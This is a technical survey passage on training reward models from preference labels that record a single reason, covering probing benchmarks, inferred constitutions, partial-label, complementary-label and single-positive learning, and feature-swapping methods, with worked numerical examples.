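A reward model trained only on overall labels might still represent separate criteria internally. To test this, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze the reward model and, for each criterion, trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the criterion from the model's embeddings. They trained each probe on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses.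 If a probe can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, the embeddings contain information about harm.

One reward model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6% across the six tasks, while the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 averaged 75.2%. The reward model's advantage was largest on harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%) and was between 2 and 5 points on the other criteria. The full results describe the chatbot as a baseline not trained on preference data, but according to the main text, the baselines were trained as reward models. If the full results are right about this, the language model already contained most of this information before it was trained on the comparisons.

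Some high benchmark scores probably mean little. Several models from different developers score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, which suggests that their probes gave the more common answer every time. Three reward models score exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, probably for the same reason. One of them is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scores 68.7%. A model can evidently learn from overall preferences without keeping information about harm in a form that a linear probe can read.

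A probe can succeed on a criterion even if the reward does not depend on it. Huo and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and used each to train a chatbot. For every criterion, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the chatbot's responses beat the starting model's on that criterion. This is the benchmark's best evidence that the chatbot learns several criteria from overall labels. But the ten reward models differed in their base model and amount of data, and either difference could have improved performance on all the criteria at once.

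### Putting preferences into words

Other researchers try to extract criteria that people can read. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model each pair of responses with the annotator's pick and ask for principles that would explain the pick, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for one response or marking the principle irrelevant. The researchers score each principle by the number of picks it reproduces minus the number it gets wrong, and the highest-scoring principles form a short list called a constitution.

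The researchers reversed every label in a set of human comparisons to check that the method learns from the labels and not just from the language model's own preferences. Without a constitution, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, they matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs.

The method can also find preferences that annotators might never give as a reason. In the Arena data, a principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and matched the annotator's pick in 57% of those. A principle of favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant picks in PRISM but only 41% in the Arena data. Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that they cannot show annotators used any of the principles.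 Annotators may have picked long responses because they were more complete.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, selects the features that best predict annotators' choices. In six data sets, 5 to 10 concepts, such as responding in several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal. *What's In My Human Feedback?* covers seven data sets and separates the preferences that a data set can measure from those that annotators express. The distinction matters here because if the responses in a data set never differ in humour, its labels cannot show whether annotators like humour.

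The features these methods find are often stylistic. *DSPA* (2026), which uses such features to steer a chatbot, reports that most of those linked to preferences concern tone, hedging and clarification, and few concern content. It attributes this to averaging over many requests, which favours features that occur everywhere. A missing dosage warning matters a great deal, but only in a few responses, so it could easily disappear in such an average.

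### Reasons nobody had and faults nobody saw

The main objection to all these methods is that a direction or principle found afterwards may not be a criterion anyone used. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet. Under a standard Bradley-Terry model, both explanations are equally plausible. Many more choices would distinguish the two explanations if class size and alphabetical order varied independently, but a language model's embeddings can differ in thousands of ways at once.

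They address this by asking a language model for plausible reasons, condensing these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and fitting the preference model using only those. In experiments with about 900 people, who each made 20 choices, this model predicted held-out choices better than one fitted on the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The gain came from the language model's general knowledge of why people choose things, which was not in the labels. For chatbot responses, which they did not test on people, 15 named dimensions captured only 14.4% of the variation that 15 principal components would.

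People's agreement with an inferred reason doesn't prove that the reason is right either. In one version of the film experiment, participants could confirm or remove the reasons the system inferred from their choices. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, but the system's predictions did not improve.

Overall judgments can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. More data reduces the effect of such random variation, but there may be too little data about any one person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* finds stable differences in how much individuals weighted features such as length, but with a median of 6 conversations per person, it could estimate those weights only poorly. Pooling everyone's choices gives more precise averages but hides who wanted what.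 *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also describes annotators constructing ratings on the spot from whatever criteria are salient. More data would not average out this effect, because the same criteria may be salient to most annotators.

A criterion that annotators never notice doesn't affect their choices. Suppose that in the two pairs from the start of this section, A is less safe because it leaves out warnings, and the annotators overlook this. They would then pick A 77% and 65% of the time, and the equations would give a weight of 0.6 for accuracy and 0 for safety. Those weights would predict these rates perfectly, and more comparisons from the same annotators would lead to the same weights. But the annotators might have rejected A in both pairs if someone had pointed out the missing warnings.

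## The view that the loss can be corrected by modelling how the reason was chosen

In the 1,000-response example, annotators who found both faults in a response recorded the factual error 80% of the time and the harmful advice 20% of the time. A developer who knew this rule might hope to infer the faults from the records. Researchers in weakly supervised learning, the study of training on incomplete or indirect labels, have solved several problems of this kind. They first specify how the record depends on the truth, often with a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each record for each true state. They then change the loss (the penalty that training minimises) so that its average over the incomplete records equals the average of the original loss over complete records. With enough data, training on the incomplete records should then produce the same model as training on complete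 ones.

The strongest results assume that each example has exactly one true label. Feedback meets this assumption if a single criterion decided each choice and the developer only wants to know which criterion it was.

### Candidate sets with one true member

An annotator's comment might mention both accuracy and tone when only one of them determined the choice. The comment is then a partial label, a set of candidates with one true member. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, studied the same problem using television footage. A screenplay lists the characters in a scene but does not identify their faces, so each face has several candidate names. Their classifier, trained on such sets, named the faces in 16 episodes of *Lost* with an error rate of 6% when there were 8 possible names and 13% when there were 32.

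Success depends on how much the wrong candidates vary. If every comment mentions accuracy, accuracy may have decided every pick or none of them. Cour and colleagues measure this problem by the ambiguity degree, ε, which is the highest probability that any wrong label accompanies the true one:

ε = max P(z is in the candidate set | example x, true label y), over all x, y and z ≠ y.

At ε = 0, every set contains only the true label. At ε = 1, at least one kind of example has a wrong label that always appears beside the true one, and no amount of data can tell the two labels apart.

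Between these extremes, a learner cannot observe how often its answers are wrong, but it can observe how often they fall outside the candidate set. Cour and colleagues prove that

rate outside the set ≤ error rate ≤ (rate outside the set) / (1 − ε).

The first inequality holds because an answer outside the set must be wrong. The second holds because a wrong answer falls outside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.75 and 2% of answers fall outside their sets, at most 8% are wrong. As ε approaches 1, the upper limit grows without bound. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, treat a bound of this kind as a sufficient condition for learning.

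A particular training method can still fail when ε is below 1. The loss that Cour and colleagues propose raises the average score of the candidate labels and lowers the score of every other label. They give an example with four labels in which label 1 appears in slightly more candidate sets than label 2, but training ranks label 2 highest. They prove that their loss is consistent under extra conditions, which hold if ε is below 1 and each input determines its label. For feedback, this would mean that the same criterion always decides a given comparison, whoever the annotator is.

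*Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same assumption for a simpler loss. The method computes the loss for each candidate and keeps only the smallest, which treats the model's best guess within the set as the true label. If the example determines its label and ε is below 1, the true label is the only one that belongs to every candidate set the example could receive. A model can therefore reduce its loss to zero on all these sets only by giving the true label a probability of 1.

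Without that assumption, the minimum loss gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose that for one kind of comparison, accuracy decides 60% of picks and safety 40%, and that annotators also mention the other criterion half the time. The records then list only accuracy in 30% of cases, only safety in 20%, and both in 50%. The minimum loss assigns all the ambiguous cases to accuracy, the likelier candidate, so the model learns 80% and 20%.

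The minimum is also hard to optimise, because an early wrong guess reinforces itself. Lv and colleagues therefore begin with equal weights on all candidates and update them during training. If g_j is the model's current probability for label j, the weight of candidate j in set S becomes

g_j / (sum of g_k over all k in S).

In the 60/40 example, these weights divide the ambiguous cases in proportion to the model's current probabilities. If p is the probability it assigns to accuracy, training converges when p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives the correct 60%.

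*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) justifies nearly the same weights by assuming a specific recording rule, rather than assuming that the example determines its label. With K labels, every candidate set that contains the true label is equally likely, except the set of all labels, which never occurs, so each possible set has probability 1/(2^(K−1) − 1). With three criteria, if accuracy decided the pick, the sets {accuracy}, {accuracy, safety} and {accuracy, tone} each have probability 1/3. Since a set is equally likely whichever of its members is true, it rules out the labels outside it but does not favour any inside it. The weights above are then the correct probabilities of the candidates, and the weighted loss has the same average as the loss on true labels, which makes the method risk-consistent.

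The second method in the same work is only classifier-consistent, meaning that it leads to the right classifier but its loss does not equal the true loss. It multiplies the model's label probabilities by the transition matrix to predict how often each candidate set should occur, then fits these predictions to the recorded sets. This works because the matrix has full rank, so different label probabilities always imply different set frequencies. The risk-consistent method performed better in experiments with deep networks.

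The uniform rule is stricter than necessary. Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, prove that the weights are correct exactly when the probability of a candidate set is the same for each of its members. This probability may vary with the text and the set. They note that the practical algorithm is the same as in the two earlier works, although each rests on different assumptions.

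Annotators could easily break this condition too. If, in the 60/40 example, they add accuracy to 80% of the comments in which safety decided, but add safety to only 20% of those in which accuracy decided, then 48% of the records list only accuracy, 8% list only safety and 44% list both. Training settles where p, the share of decisions the model credits to accuracy, satisfies p = 0.48 + 0.44p, which gives 86% instead of 60%. The ambiguity degree is 0.8, so the bound still holds, but it does not prevent this error.

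### Labels that name a criterion that did not decide

An annotator may find it easier to give a complementary label, which rules a criterion out, for example by saying that tone did not decide the pick. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the label is equally likely to name any of the K − 1 wrong classes. A developer can make this assumption hold by choosing a criterion at random, asking whether it decided the pick, and keeping only the "no" answers.

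Let η_k be the probability that criterion k decided the pick, given the text. The probability that the annotator rules out k is then

c_k = (1 − η_k) / (K − 1), which gives η_k = 1 − (K − 1)c_k.

If ℓ_k is the model's loss when k is the true answer, its expected loss is the sum of η_k ℓ_k over all criteria. Substituting for η_k gives

expected loss = E[(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K) − (K − 1)ℓ_named],

where E is the average over the records and "named" is the criterion that the annotator ruled out. The right-hand side contains no true labels, so the developer can estimate it from complementary labels alone. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

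Suppose accuracy decided an annotator's choice, and the model gives accuracy, safety and tone probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The losses are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, which sum to 4.27. If the annotator rules out safety, the corrected loss is 4.27 − 2 × 1.61 = 1.05. If the annotator rules out tone, it is 4.27 − 2 × 2.30 = −0.34 after rounding. The two corrected losses average 0.36, which is the true loss, but the second is negative, which a true loss can never be.

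The negative values are a problem because each training example usually has only one complementary label. If that label rules out tone, the model can lower its corrected loss without limit by pushing the probability of tone towards zero. With a probability of 0.001 for tone and an equal split between the other two, the corrected loss is about −5.5, although the model has learned nothing about whether accuracy or safety decided the judgment. Only labels from other annotators that ruled out accuracy or safety for the same example would prevent this.

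When Ishida and colleagues trained a simple linear model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimated loss fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on new digits peaked at about the same time and then declined. With a more flexible network, the estimated loss became negative much sooner. To correct this, they proposed either preventing each class's part of the estimate from falling below zero or reversing the training step when it did.

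Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, tested whether the problem came from using a single fixed label. They trained one set of models with the same complementary label for each image throughout, and another with a newly drawn label on every pass. The estimated loss became severely negative with fixed labels but did not stay negative with new ones. They also found that training steps from the unbiased loss matched, on average, those that true labels would have produced, but individual steps varied so much that they often pointed in a very different direction.

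Their alternative, −log(1 − p_named), penalises the probability that the model gives to the ruled-out class. It is a biased estimate of the true loss, but its training steps varied far less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its average squared error in estimating the training step was about 250 times smaller than the unbiased loss's with one type of network. With another type, the unbiased loss reached 10.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The two remedies from Ishida and colleagues raised this to 30.8% and 37.4%, and the alternative loss reached 47.1%.

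Under the uniform rule, the alternative loss is equivalent to the classifier-consistent method. The model predicts that the annotator will rule out class k with probability (1 − p_k)/(K − 1), and the negative log of this probability differs from the alternative loss, −log(1 − p_k), only by a constant. Predicting the annotator's records from the true class therefore worked better than inverting the rule to reconstruct the true loss.

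For a rule that isn't uniform, Chou and colleagues give a general formula that multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. To use it, the developer must know the matrix, and Ishida and colleagues call estimating it "fairly difficult without strong assumptions".

### Why several criteria break the mathematics

These derivations all rely on the probabilities of the possible labels adding up to 1. Evidence against tone is then evidence for accuracy or safety, and if there are two candidate labels, one must be false. Neither inference holds for faults in a response. An answer can be both inaccurate and unsafe, so ruling out a tone problem still leaves an error, harm or both as possibilities.

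Restricting the question to the deciding criterion doesn't always help. In the medicine example, accuracy contributed 1.2 to the difference in reward, safety −0.8 and tone 0.2. Without accuracy's contribution, annotators would have tended to choose the other answer, so accuracy can reasonably count as the deciding criterion. In the second pair, safety contributed 0.4 and tone 0.2, and either alone would have favoured the same answer. No criterion decided that choice in the same sense, though the developer could define the largest contribution as decisive.

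Even a perfect answer to the narrower question would omit much of the judgment. A developer who knows that accuracy decided the first pair still doesn't know that the missing warning counted against the chosen answer. Developers could use partial-label and complementary-label methods to learn how often each criterion decides the choice, but training a reward model also requires information about the criteria that were outweighed.

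### One recorded label out of several true ones

Single-positive learning matches the feedback more closely, since an example may have many true labels and the annotator records only one. In their experiments with one randomly kept label per photograph, Cole and colleagues also tested methods meant to recover the unrecorded labels. The most elaborate, ROLE, estimates every unrecorded label. It trains these estimates and the classifier to agree with each other, while also fitting the recorded labels and keeping the predicted number of labels per image close to the true average. Cole and colleagues suggest informally that this might work because networks learn correct labels more easily than arbitrary ones, so the estimates should move towards the true labels.

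The table gives mean average precision on the four photograph collections when the researchers trained the whole network. The last column gives the best result from any of their methods that used one label per image.

| Collection | Possible labels | All labels recorded | One label, others treated as absent | One label, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 20 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
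| COCO | 80 | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 52.6 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| CUB | 312 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 20.3 |

On VOC and NUS-WIDE, the better methods recovered roughly four-fifths of the loss. When only the final layer was trained, on fixed features, ROLE scored 86.5 on VOC with one-twentieth of the labels, compared with 86.7 for complete labels. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the methods recovered less than a tenth of the loss. An average CUB image has more than 30 true attributes, over ten times as many as in the other collections. Feedback on a few broad criteria may resemble VOC, while feedback on a long checklist would be closer to CUB.

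To train ROLE, Cole and colleagues also calculated the average number of true labels per image from the complete data and used fully labelled images to choose the training settings. A developer with only one reason per response would lack both the average and the fully labelled examples, but could obtain them by auditing a sample of responses.

In *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023) repeated the COCO experiment with recording rules meant to be closer to human behaviour than a random choice. One rule favoured objects that took up more of the picture, another objects near the centre, and a third the categories people had spotted most often in an earlier study. They tested four training methods, again with fixed features.

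Precision fell by an average of 7.3 points compared with random choice when the rule favoured large objects, about 3 when it favoured often-spotted categories, and 1.4 when it favoured central objects. The method that did best with random labels fell from 70.7 to 61.2 under the size rule. The random-choice figures came from the papers that introduced each method, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. ROLE scored about 66 under every rule except size, where it scored 60.1.

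Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *One Positive Label is Sufficient*, make the boldest claim for this approach. They derive a corrected loss that, they argue, leads to the same classifier as complete labels. Let d_j be the probability that label j is true given the example, and let c be the number of possible labels. If the annotator recorded label r, the corrected loss is

[1 / (c × d_r)] × sum over j of [d_j × (loss if j is present) + (1 − d_j) × (loss if j is absent)].

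The formula requires d_j for every label, but these are the probabilities that the classifier is supposed to learn. The recorded label affects only the weight in front of the sum, so one label is enough only if the other probabilities are already known. Suppose a response contains both an error and a harm, but a developer reads the blanks as "no" and so uses 0.8 for the error and 0.2 for the harm. The loss is then smallest when the classifier predicts 0.8 and 0.2, so training reproduces the mistake.

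The derivation also treats the probability that annotators record a label as equal to the probability that the label is true. Across all labels, the probabilities of being recorded sum to 1, while the probabilities of being true sum to the expected number of true labels. The two can therefore be equal only when examples have one true label on average.

In practice, Xu and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by assuming that similar examples have similar labels. They start from a classifier trained by treating the blanks as "no". Their method outperformed several others on twelve data sets from which they had removed all but one label. This is evidence that similarity between examples can supply some of the missing information, but the theorem doesn't show when it will.

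### What a known rule can recover

Even if the developer knew the recording rule perfectly, some information would be missing, as the transition matrix for the 1,000-response example shows. Each column of the matrix represents a true state, and each row gives the probability of one record in each state.

| Record | Neither fault | Error only | Harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
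| Error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The developer predicts how often a record will occur by multiplying each entry in the record's row by the share of responses in the corresponding state and adding the results. With unlimited data, the developer knows the frequencies of the three records but not the shares of the four states. Without further assumptions, a weighted sum of those shares is identifiable only if its weights are a linear combination of the matrix's rows.

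The share of responses with at least one fault passes this test. Its weights are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the sum of the error and harm rows, so the share is 38% + 12% = 50%. The share with harmful advice fails. Its weights are 0, 0, 1 and 1. To match the 0 for "error only" and the 1 for "harm only", the developer must use the harm row once and leave out the error row, but then the last entry is 0.2 instead of 1.

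The records are therefore compatible with harm rates from 12% to 50%. The rate would be 12% if no response had both faults, so that 380 contained only an error and 120 only harm. It would be 50% if 475 responses had both faults and 25 had only harm. Annotators would then record an error in 380 of the 475 (80%), and harm in the other 95 and the 25, for a total of 120. The true rate is 20%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

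The ambiguity degree leads to the same conclusion if each combination of faults counts as a separate class. A record of "error" is then a partial label with two candidates, "error only" and "both". Whenever the true class is "error only", the candidate set also contains "both", so the ambiguity degree is 1 and the bound of Cour and colleagues gives no guarantee.

One more fact can be enough to determine the harm rate. Suppose an audit finds an average of 0.6 faults per response. Half the responses have at least one fault, so the additional 0.1 must come from responses with two. So 10% have both faults, and the harm rate is 20%. ROLE used the same kind of average, which suggests why it helped.

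An assumption can also produce a single answer, but it may be wrong. If the developer assumed that errors and harm occur independently, they would calculate a harm rate of about 17.5% from the records and the 80/20 rule. This is too low because the two faults occur together more often than independence would predict.

The problem grows quickly with the number of criteria. K possible faults can combine in 2^K ways, but an annotator who records at most one fault can produce only K + 1 records. The 14 harm categories in GLiGuard's training data give 16,384 combinations but only 15 possible records. A single average would leave most combinations undetermined.

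### Several annotators, one reason each

The range from 12% to 50% applies to a developer who sees only the records. The texts can supply more information if a response's text determines which faults it has. For example, if many annotators judge one response independently, and 80% record an error and 20% record harm, the response must have both faults, provided that annotators record only real ones. A learner can therefore collect every fault that anyone recorded, whereas a learner with partial labels looks for the one label common to all the sets.

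A reward model that recognises the faults can do something similar by pooling the records of responses that look alike. In the original example, it predicted 0.8 for error and 0.2 for harm when both were present. If the developer counted every fault with a prediction clearly above zero, the response would receive the full penalty of 4 and the reversal would disappear. But the model would make the same predictions for a group of similar-looking responses of which 80% had only an error and 20% had only harm. The correction therefore works only if the response determines its whole set of faults, which extends the assumption of Lv and colleagues that the example determines its label, and if the model can distinguish the two cases.

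With few annotators, the less noticeable fault often goes unrecorded. If a response has both faults and each annotator independently names the harm 20% of the time, the probability that none of them names it is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 with five annotators and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 with ten. It would take 14 annotators to bring the probability below 5%, or 59 if each named the harm only 5% of the time. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators for each comparison, so at the 20% rate the harm would go unrecorded in about a third to a half of such cases.

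The developer needs fewer annotators to estimate how common each fault is, because disagreements can be counted across many responses. With two annotators per response and the 80/20 rule, 32% of responses with both faults would have each fault recorded once. In the example, that is 32 responses, and dividing by 0.32 gives the correct total of 100.

With three annotators per response, the developer could even work out the rule, if it were the same for every response with both faults. On average, 38.4 responses would receive two records of error and one of harm, and 9.6 would receive two of harm and one of error. From this 4 to 1 ratio, the developer could infer that annotators choose the error 80% of the time, and then use the 48 mixed cases to estimate how many responses have both faults. The developer still could not tell from any of these calculations which of the responses with unanimous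 records have both faults.

Yu, Ding and Bach (2022), in *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers*, prove a more general result for labelers that may be wrong, disagree or abstain. Each labeler gives a set of possible classes for an example, and only one class is true. If the labelers' outputs are independent given the true class and meet some mild conditions, their accuracies are generically identifiable (that is, identifiable outside exceptional cases) without any true labels, although the data alone don't determine which class has which name. In three text classification tasks, adding labelers that gave sets of classes raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

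This correction requires annotators to judge independently. If they share a habit of overlooking harm in long responses, asking more of them adds little. Adding annotators also increases the chance of a false record of harm. If each annotator had a 2% chance of recording harm where there was none, at least one of ten would do so for 18% of harmless responses. The developer would then need to decide how many annotators must record a fault before it counts as evidence, and would miss some real faults that annotators rarely name.

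### Applying the corrections to preference data

No published work since 2025 appears to apply these corrections to preference comparisons that record one reason. The nearest work concerns labels for single items. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) treats toxicity as a multi-label problem and discusses using the methods of Cole and colleagues and Xu and colleagues to recover missing labels. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) addresses single-positive labels that record what is most salient, which is closer to how an annotator might choose a reason.

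Comparisons make the recovery harder, because each criterion can favour either response or neither. Three criteria can therefore combine in 27 ways, but an annotator who picks one response and gives one reason has only six possible answers. Annotators also normally give a reason that favours the response they chose. In the medicine example, nobody who chose response A would give its missing warning as the reason, however many people the developer asked.

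The warning could still appear in the records of annotators who chose B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 35% would choose B, and safety is the only criterion on which B was better. If everyone who chose B named safety, a group of five annotators would fail to record it only 11% of the time. A developer who kept only the majority's choice and the reasons given for it would discard those records.

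## The view that naming one reason tells the learner what did not matter

The corrections for a known recording rule treat an unmentioned criterion as unknown. Another view is that the omission is informative, because people who explain a choice usually mention what mattered to them. If an annotator prefers an answer "because it is accurate", the developer learns that accuracy mattered and, on this view, that tone and length did not. This inference is about what influenced the choice, whereas reading the blanks as "no" is a judgment about the response. An answer may be badly phrased even though its phrasing had no effect on the annotator.

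### New comparisons from unmentioned features

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn this inference into a training method. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum over separate features. Users say which of two examples they prefer, and also which they prefer on each feature, for instance which of two mushrooms has the better colour. The training loss is

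loss = (1 − β) × overall loss + β × feature loss.

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses. The overall loss compares the total rewards of the two examples, and the feature loss compares their rewards on one feature at a time. The constant β sets the balance between them, and 0.5 worked best in the experiments.

Users also say which features mattered to their choice. The method treats the other features as irrelevant to that comparison, swaps their values between the two examples, and keeps the label. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two-feature items. A user prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the most important. If the second feature did not matter, the user should also prefer ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨10, 1⟩, so the developer gets a second training pair without asking another question.

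The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features, because the developer can swap any combination of them. If a user names one of six features, swapping the other five gives up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 new pairs. Naming three gives up to 7, and naming all six gives none. The method swaps only the values that appear in the original pair, because a feature that was irrelevant to one comparison may matter in another.

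Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users choosing between mushrooms. Each mushroom had six features, such as smell and texture, and each feature had three possible values. The reward depended on one, three or all six features. The combined method reached an accurate reward model with fewer comparisons than training on overall labels alone. The feature questions and the swaps each helped, especially when there were few comparisons. The gains were largest when few features mattered, which fits the fact that swapping can produce more pairs when more features are irrelevant. But the simulated users always named every relevant feature, so inferring that unnamed features did not matter was correct by design.

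A second test used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study of flight booking. Flights had eight features, including price, number of stops and airline, and one person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than overall labels alone. However, these people were describing a whole set of preferences rather than explaining a single choice, so they had more reason to be complete.

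Finally, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 for each of three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 questions using reward functions the researchers had taught them. The combined method again did best, particularly when few features mattered. People who compared every feature without describing the important ones found the task harder than those who gave only overall labels, and took longer. People who also described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in any of these. It also can't show how fully people explain their own preferences, since participants applied ones they were given.

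### When a swap gives the wrong label

A swapped pair can have the wrong label if an unmentioned feature mattered. Let D be the chosen example's reward minus the other example's reward, and let S be the part of D that comes from the swapped features. Swapping reverses the sign of S, so the new difference is D − 2S. The original label is still right only if S is less than half of D.

Suppose an annotator compares a faultless response with one that contains both a factual error and harmful advice. With the penalties from the 1,000-response example, 1 for the error and 3 for the harm, D is 4. The annotator prefers the faultless response and names the error. The method then swaps the unmentioned harm, which moves the harmful advice into the response that had no faults:

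| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | No faults | Error and harm | 4 |
| Swapped pair | Harm only | Error only | 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 |

The new pair ranks a response with harmful advice above one with a factual error. Annotators comparing the two would prefer the response with the error 88% of the time.

If annotators name the error in 80% of such comparisons and the harm in 20%, the swaps will favour the harmful response 80% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. Real comparisons between the two responses will partly correct this, but with equal numbers of real and swapped comparisons, the harmful response will still win 46% of the time, and the reward model will treat the two faults as almost equally serious.

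The swap keeps the label correct when the unmentioned criterion counted against the chosen answer, even if that criterion mattered to the judgment. In the medicine example, an annotator who chooses answer A may name accuracy, although safety counted against A by 0.8. Swapping safety then makes A better on all three criteria and raises the difference in reward from 0.6 to 2.2.

Asking annotators for the most important criterion doesn't remove the problem. With two criteria, the label on the swapped pair will be right if the named one contributed more, but giving both pairs the same label still trains the model to put no weight on the other criterion. With three criteria, the label itself can be wrong. If accuracy, safety and tone contribute 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, an annotator may correctly name accuracy as the most important, yet swapping the other two changes the difference from 2.5 to −0.5 and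 reverses the preference.

The method is also harder to apply to chatbots. A developer can swap the weights of two mushrooms in a table but, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, cannot easily swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

### Strict and weaker readings of a reason

A developer can use the inference without editing the examples. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReCouPLe, a method for robots. Each comparison between two recorded movements comes with one written reason, which a language model converts into a direction in embedding space. The method splits the reward for each movement into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice.

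They test two assumptions about the remainder. The strict one is that the remainder is equal for both movements, so only the stated reason favoured either. The weaker one is only that the stated reason made a bigger difference than everything else.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in the other. The researchers then swapped the colours. Averaged over the two tasks, a reward model trained without reasons ranked 71% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 88% for the strict version and 72% for the weaker version. A baseline adapted from Peng and colleagues also scored 71%. It used the stated reason as an extra comparison but did not treat unmentioned features as irrelevant. The improvement in this test therefore came from the inference about what did not matter. With four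 training tasks the advantage almost disappeared, at 88% for the strict version and 86% without reasons.

The strict version had favourable conditions because only size mattered. In another experiment, several aspects of the movement affected each choice, and the simulated annotator was more likely to name those that contributed more. Background colour was the misleading clue. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the weaker version was right 79% and 90% of the time on the two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version. Without reasons, the scores were 37% and 23%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the strict version may penalise legitimate differences when the movements also differ in other relevant ways.

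The results also depend on how strictly a developer enforces the inference that unmentioned features are irrelevant. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm learns how to carry a mug from demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model guesses which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. One approach sets the others to zero, so the reward model can never use them. The other only penalises the reward model when its output changes with them. Both worked well when the researchers supplied the correct list. With the language model's guesses, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations increased, while the penalty remained effective. A penalty lets strong evidence in the data override a mistaken assumption that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant.

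### Learning from a named difference alone

A named reason can be useful even if the learner infers nothing about the others. The clearest mathematical results concern Discriminative Feature Feedback, a method of teaching a classifier that Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2018). Each round has three steps:

1. The learner classifies a new example and points to an earlier example that it considers similar.
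2. If the answer is right, the teacher says nothing.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class and names one feature that distinguishes the two examples.

For instance, the learner might classify a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water. The feature only has to separate a group that includes seahorses from a group that includes horses. It does not have to separate all fish from all mammals, and here it doesn't, because whales also live in water.

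Suppose the examples fall into m groups, each belonging to a single class, and a single feature separates any two groups of different classes. The learner keeps a list of rules made up of conditions the teacher has supplied. After the learner misclassifies the seahorse, the rule that led from horses to "mammal" gains the condition "does not live in water", which excludes the seahorse's whole group from then on. The list has at most one rule per group, and each rule has at most m conditions. Every mistake adds one condition, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

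With 10 groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the examples have 20 features or infinitely many. If the teacher uses only q different features, the number of mistakes is also at most q × m. In one run of a small test with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

An earlier objection to overall labels was that two responses differ in thousands of ways, any of which could explain the choice. Naming one difference greatly narrows the possibilities. Seahorses also lack hair and hooves, but the teacher does not mention this, and the omission does not affect the rules. If the developer swapped the unmentioned features instead, a seahorse with hair and hooves would still count as a fish.

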